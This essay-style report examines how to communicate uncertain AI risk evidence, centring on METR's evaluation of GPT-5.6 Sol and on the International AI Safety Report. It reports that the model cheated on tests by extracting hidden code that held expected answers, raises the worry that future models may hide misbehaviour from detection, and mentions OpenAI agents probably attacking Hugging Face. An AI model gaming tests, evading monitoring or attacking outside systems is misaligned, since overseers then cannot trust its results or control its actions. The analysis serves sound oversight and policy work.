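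The method works best when experts can draw the diagram. They may disagree about what belongs in a diagram of AI's long-term risks, in which case researchers would have to draw rival versions. The method is easier to use for a single test. For instance, interviews could show whether people mistake a time horizon for how long an AI system can keep running.

A well-written report can still answer the wrong question. *Understanding Risk* (1996), by a committee of the US National Research Council, argued that the people affected by a decision should help to frame the analysis instead of only hearing its results. In what it called an analytic-deliberative process, affected people, officials and scientists first discuss what they need to know and which harms count. The scientists then do the analysis, and everyone considers what it means. They may return to an earlier step if new questions arise.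 Cambridge's review board did part of this, though the city manager chose its question.

The process is slow, and with AI nearly everyone is an affected party. One way to choose participants is at random. In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen residents of Belgium spent three weekends discussing how Europe should use and govern AI. They discussed the technology in general, so the panel does not show how ordinary people would deal with a disputed test result. A smaller version of the process might be enough for disputes of that kind. Before a test begins, a few officials and outside experts could agree with the tester on what the result will be used for and how to score awkward cases.

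### The three scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns readers that the time horizon is not how long the AI system runs.

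To estimate a time horizon, researchers give a model many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A simple form of the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person would need for a task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how the testers treat such attempts. The last column uses the formula with b = 1, a value chosen only for illustration.

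| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied success on a 40-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Over 87% |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. The middle estimate has a very wide interval because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

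A short public version could read:

> OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated so often in software tests that METR, the non-profit that ran them, could not reliably measure its ability. If cheating counts as failure, the model can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours (the true figure could plausibly be from 5 to 40). If cheating counts as success, the figure is over 270 hours, which is more than the tests can reliably measure. METR does not rely on either figure. Based on other evidence, it thinks the model is not far ahead of the best existing ones and could not take over AI research from people. OpenAI supplied some of that evidence and had to approve METR's report before publication.

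This draft leaves out the 71-hour figure because people who see conflicting figures tend to settle somewhere in the middle. Readers shown 11, 71 and 270 hours would probably take 71 as a sensible compromise, even though its confidence interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Officials have more time and may need to answer questions about the 71-hour figure, so their briefing includes all three.

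| Heading | Briefing for an official, 26 June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| What is agreed | The model cheated at a record rate for METR's tests of public models. These tests cannot give a reliable figure for its ability. |
| What is disputed | How to score the cheating. The time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR discards those attempts and over 270 if it counts as success. METR thinks the model is not far ahead of others, but has relied partly on OpenAI's own scores. |
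| What would settle it | New long tasks whose answers the model cannot reach, and a repeat of the old ones with clearer instructions. To judge the model's conduct, outsiders also need access to OpenAI's internal monitoring. |
| What holds under every reading | Anyone who uses the model for important work should check the results with tests it cannot see and restrict its access to sensitive systems. Nobody should base a contract or a legal threshold on these figures. |

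Some decisions depend on which estimate officials use. Suppose a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt at 11.3 hours but covered at 71 or 270. An official who could not wait for better tests would have to weigh the burden of needless duties against the risk of leaving a more capable model unregulated. If the law specified how to count cheating, the company and its critics could not each choose the rule that suited them.

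The briefing treats the model's conduct separately from its ability because the cheating is a finding in itself. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR added that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Most people would take a fall in cheating as good news, so a report should explain in advance that it could also mean models are hiding it better.

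METR's reassurance was debatable even in June, because catching obvious misbehaviour doesn't show that a company would catch hidden misbehaviour. It looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI took a week to find that its own agents were probably responsible. An official who received the June briefing should have been sent a correction in July that explained the reason for it.

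METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A sentence about who could have stopped publication belongs in even the shortest version, because people who cannot check a result judge it by its source.

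Some of the technology press handled the uncertainty well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the cheating and described the performance figures as barely usable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to bathroom scales that show 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. The comparison explains in two sentences why METR distrusted its own figures, but it doesn't convey that the model was trying to fool the test.

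### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

Officials who want a broader view than a single test can turn to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel includes nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The writers had full discretion over the content, so no government could remove a finding it disliked.

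The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page about it. People who disagree about regulation can therefore accept the same account of the evidence, and critics cannot easily dismiss the science as a cover for a policy. But officials still have to work out which measures make sense no matter which experts are right. The report could help them with much of this, without recommending anything, by setting out which measures would be worthwhile under each of the main expert views.

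One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains why the choice is difficult, summarising the report's point that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible but acting on too little evidence has its own risks. This summary is fair to people who want early action and to people who want to wait. On its own, it doesn't help an official decide how much evidence is enough for a particular measure, which depends on the measure's cost and whether it could be reversed.

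Some of the report's wording is less helpful. It calls the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. That description is accurate, but in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, this kind of verbal hedge reduced trust the most. Readers also can't tell from it whether experts differ by a factor of two or a thousand.

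The first edition, published in January 2025, was more informative about the possibility that people lose control of AI. It reported that some experts considered this implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. Describing three positions is better than quoting one optimist and one pessimist, and it includes the most serious possibility. But a reader can't tell whether the experts were evenly divided or nearly all held the same view.

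The contributors could answer that by publishing their own anonymous estimates, as Saeri and colleagues did with their Delphi panel. A good argument against this is that the contributors are not a random sample of AI researchers, and newspapers would probably reduce the results to one frightening or reassuring number, as they did with the AI Impacts survey. Publishing the full range of estimates, with a plain definition of the harm and an account of how the organisers chose the experts, would reduce but not remove both problems. Officials would still learn more from this than from the phrase "some experts".
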